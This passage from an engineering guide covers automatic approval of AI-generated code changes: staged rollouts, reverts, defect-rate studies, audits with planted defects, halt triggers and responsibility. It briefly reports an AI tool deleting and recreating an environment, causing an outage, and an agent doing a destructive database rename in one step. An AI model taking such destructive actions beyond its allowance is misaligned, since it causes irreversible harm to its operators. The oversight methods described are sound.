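The first stage has to last long enough for a fault to appear. Suppose the shop takes 2,000 orders a day and sends 5% of them, or 100, to the new version. A fault that affects one order in 100 has a 37% chance of affecting none of them on the first day (0.99¹⁰⁰). After three days, that chance falls to 5%. By then about three customers will have hit the fault, compared with 60 if everyone had received the new version at once.

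Monitoring should compare the old and new versions over the same hours, because an alarm with a fixed threshold may go off on a busy evening and miss a fault on a quiet morning. It should also cover business results such as abandoned baskets, which would reveal the £500 delivery charge.

An automatic rollback restores the old version, but removing the fault from the code is harder. If the release contained 30 changes, the rollback withdraws all 30, and somebody has to find the bad one. Smaller releases shorten this search. The revert of the bad change should go through the queue like any other change, because later code may depend on what it removes. If the shop corrected the gift page and then reverted only the switch to pence, the gift page would be wrong again.

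Deferred review adds a human check after the merge, but the check has to happen soon. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, half of the first fixes made within 30 days of a merge came in the first week, so a reviewer who opens the change two weeks later will often be too late. The system should name the reviewer when the change merges, set a deadline of a day or two, and stop allowing the author deferred review if overdue reviews build up.

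### What a revert cannot undo

A revert restores the code, but not everything the code has done.

| Harm | What remains after the revert | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout writes customers' addresses to a public log | Copies that other people have made | A person reviews any edit that sends or records customer data |
| A change exposes a password | Anyone who copied it can still use it | Replace the password immediately |
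| Orders store the wrong shipping price | Wrong records, and invoices based on them | Keep the original values so that the team can recalculate |
| A database migration deletes a column | The old code returns but its data doesn't | Add the new column first and delete the old one much later |
| Checkout charges customers twice | The charges, until someone refunds them | Limit payments per order |

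A database migration changes how a program stores its data. To move shipping prices to a new column safely, the shop can add the column, write every price to both columns, switch the pages that read prices to the new one, and delete the old column only after several weeks without problems. Until the deletion, the team can return to the old code without losing any orders. An agent asked to "rename the column" may do everything in one step. If the team then needed the old column back, restoring a backup would recover it but lose any orders placed since then.

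AI tools can cause damage without any change being merged. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reports that Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour outage after its AI tool Kiro deleted and recreated an environment. Preventing this kind of damage requires limiting what an agent may delete.

### How often merged generated code turns out to be faulty

Several studies have followed generated changes after the merge. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, studied 3.52 million changes at Google, focusing on those in C++. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged changes in public projects for 90 days. *Who Finishes the Job?* and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compare agents' changes with human ones in public projects.

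| Study | What it counted | Generated changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tran and colleagues | Reverts | About 0.9 times the human rate | |
| Kraishan | Apparent reverts within 90 days | 6.1% to 14.5%, by agent | 11.5% |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | Confirmed fixes within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* | Changes traced as the source of a later bug fix | Slightly fewer | |

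Google's low revert rate is encouraging, but it applies to code that had passed an unusually demanding review. Generated changes there drew 1.92 times as many comments that blocked the merge and failed their builds about 1.3 times as often. Reviewers and automated checks probably removed many faults that would otherwise have led to reverts, so a company that stops reading such changes can't expect the same rate. The revert rate also doesn't capture gradual growth in resource use. Over the year, computing cost grew about 5% more in functions written mostly by AI than in human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more.

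The results from public projects depend heavily on the method. In Kraishan's study of five agents, OpenAI's Codex had the lowest revert rate, about half the human rate, and Devin had the highest. But in *Who Finishes the Job?*, Codex had the highest rate of confirmed fixes, at 5.5%, compared with 3.7% for Devin. Both studies use the same collection of changes from late 2024 to July 2025, though they select different projects. Kraishan counted a change as reverted if the message on a later edit to its most-edited file mentioned a revert, which could include reverts of somebody else's edit.

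The confirmed fixes are the best of these measures, because people and a language model checked whether each later change repaired the earlier one. That check reduced the share of agents' changes that seemed to need a fix from 22.9% to 4.5%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* finds fixes by keywords such as "fail" and "crash", so its small difference in the agents' favour is weaker evidence.

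Merged changes can still have quality problems. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a static analyser on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that they often introduced new problems, mostly in maintainability. Larger changes introduced more problems, and change size explained most of the apparent difference between agents in how many they introduced.

The AI review company CodeRabbit says generated code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human code, a figure included in material collected by Agarwal and colleagues. This figure counts issues in changes rather than escaped defects. The 2025 DORA survey of software teams found a correlation between AI use and more self-reported failed changes and rework, according to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025* (2025).

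Danjou measured how often changes failed in the merge queue. AI-assisted changes failed 1.9% of the time and other changes 4.4%. The difference held for small and large changes, and in 21 of the 27 codebases where the rates differed. However, these figures cover only faults that the queue caught before merging, and a change counts as AI-assisted only if the tool signed it. Danjou concludes that teams should stop treating AI-assisted changes more strictly, which goes too far for a company deciding whether to leave those changes unread.

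None of these sources compares how often generated and human-written code cause production incidents. Meta reports that changes reviewed by RADAR caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of all other changes, but this figure doesn't separate generated code from human-written code.

### Auditing automatic approval

A company therefore has to measure its own escaped defects. Waiting for incidents is too slow, and Adams and colleagues note that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, or blame the wrong change when several merge close together. An audit can combine four checks:

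1. Read a random sample closely. The server should pick from all automatically approved changes, so that nobody can avoid the awkward ones. The auditor should run the code and form an opinion before seeing the AI reviewer's.

2. Plant known defects. Send faulty changes through the whole automatic route, with a block at the end so that none can merge, and count how many get approval. Give some to the auditors as well, to find out what share they catch.

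3. Replay past incidents, as Anthropic did with its AI reviewer, and include harmless changes from the same weeks to count false alarms. Prefer recent incidents, since a model may have seen older ones in training or the team may have written rules to catch them.

4. Keep a random group under full human review. If 10% of eligible changes always go to a reviewer before merging, the team can see what the other 90% are missing. Suppose reviewers find serious problems in 4 of 200 such changes. Then about 36 of the 1,800 that merged unread probably have similar problems, though with so few cases the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 90.

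Only the last check shows what human review would have added. It has to continue after the trial period because the agents, the kinds of work they do and the code keep changing.

### How many clean audits are enough

If a fraction p of changes are defective, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so

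np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a 1% defect rate therefore takes about 300 clean audits, as in the trial of stronger tests, and ruling out 0.1% takes 3,000. If the audits find one defect, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and ruling out 0.1% takes roughly 4,700 audits.

This assumes that auditors notice every defect. If they catch only half, a true defect rate of 0.1% looks like 0.05%, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 6,000 clean audits. The planted defects give an estimate of the catch rate, but a rough one if the trial is small. If auditors find 12 of 24 planted defects, their true catch rate could be as low as 30%, and ruling out 0.1% would then take 10,000 clean audits.

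A small team can't realistically do the audits that strict targets require. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 audits take 1,000 hours. If the shop automatically approves seven changes a day, it won't have 3,000 to audit until its second year. It could audit 300 in about nine weeks by reading every automatically approved change, and it should claim only what those 300 audits support. For rarer faults, it has to rely on releasing changes gradually and keeping irreversible ones out of the automatic route.

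The rule also assumes that the sample represents what will merge next. A team that finds no problems in three thousand deletions of unused code has learned nothing about new features, so it needs to count each class of change separately and restart the counts when the model changes.

### When to tighten or stop

The team needs triggers for everyday operation as well as for the trial:

- Stop all automatic approval if an unread change causes harm that a revert can't undo, if a change merges without a required check, or if nobody has read the audit sample by its deadline.
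- After a production incident, keep the tool or class of change that caused it out of automatic approval until someone has found out which check should have caught the fault and has repaired that check.
- Tighten the threshold when an audit finds too many defects. If the limit is 1%, 100 audits would find three or more by luck about 8% of the time, and four or more about 2% of the time. Four is therefore a reasonable trigger.
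- Tighten it if the checks start approving planted defects that they used to catch, or if reviewers find more serious problems in the randomly chosen group.

A halt stops only new changes. Somebody also has to search the changes already merged under the same rule, because an agent that made a mistake once may have made it in 50 places.

A halt also sends work back to reviewers. At 35 changes a day, the shop's reviewers could still handle the seven that used to merge automatically, but the average wait would return to a full working day. If automatic approval had let the total grow to 50, they couldn't keep up, and the team would be under pressure to ignore its own triggers for halting. The team should decide in advance which work will wait.

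### Who is responsible for a change nobody read

The agent's supplier will probably not accept responsibility for the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research showing that agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for generated code. It also cites a finding that developers feel less ownership of code as agents work more independently. The person who is formally responsible may therefore not feel that the code is theirs, so a company needs to decide explicitly who is responsible.

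One workable arrangement divides responsibility among three people. The developer who requested the change is responsible for whether it was needed and for getting it fixed. The owner of the approval rule is responsible for letting that class of change merge unread and for the audits that justify doing so. The on-call engineer restores the service and can halt automatic approval without asking the other two. For scheduled maintenance that no developer requested, the tool's owner takes the developer's role.

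Each merge should record these names, the version of the rule, the models involved and the check results. Otherwise an investigator may be unable to tell whether the change broke the rule or the rule was too loose.

When a change merged without human review turns out to be faulty, a human reviewer should always read both the fix and the original change. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, 69.6% of confirmed fixes came from the same agent that made the faulty change. If both the original change and its fix qualify for automatic approval, a fault can appear in production and disappear again without anyone learning why it happened.
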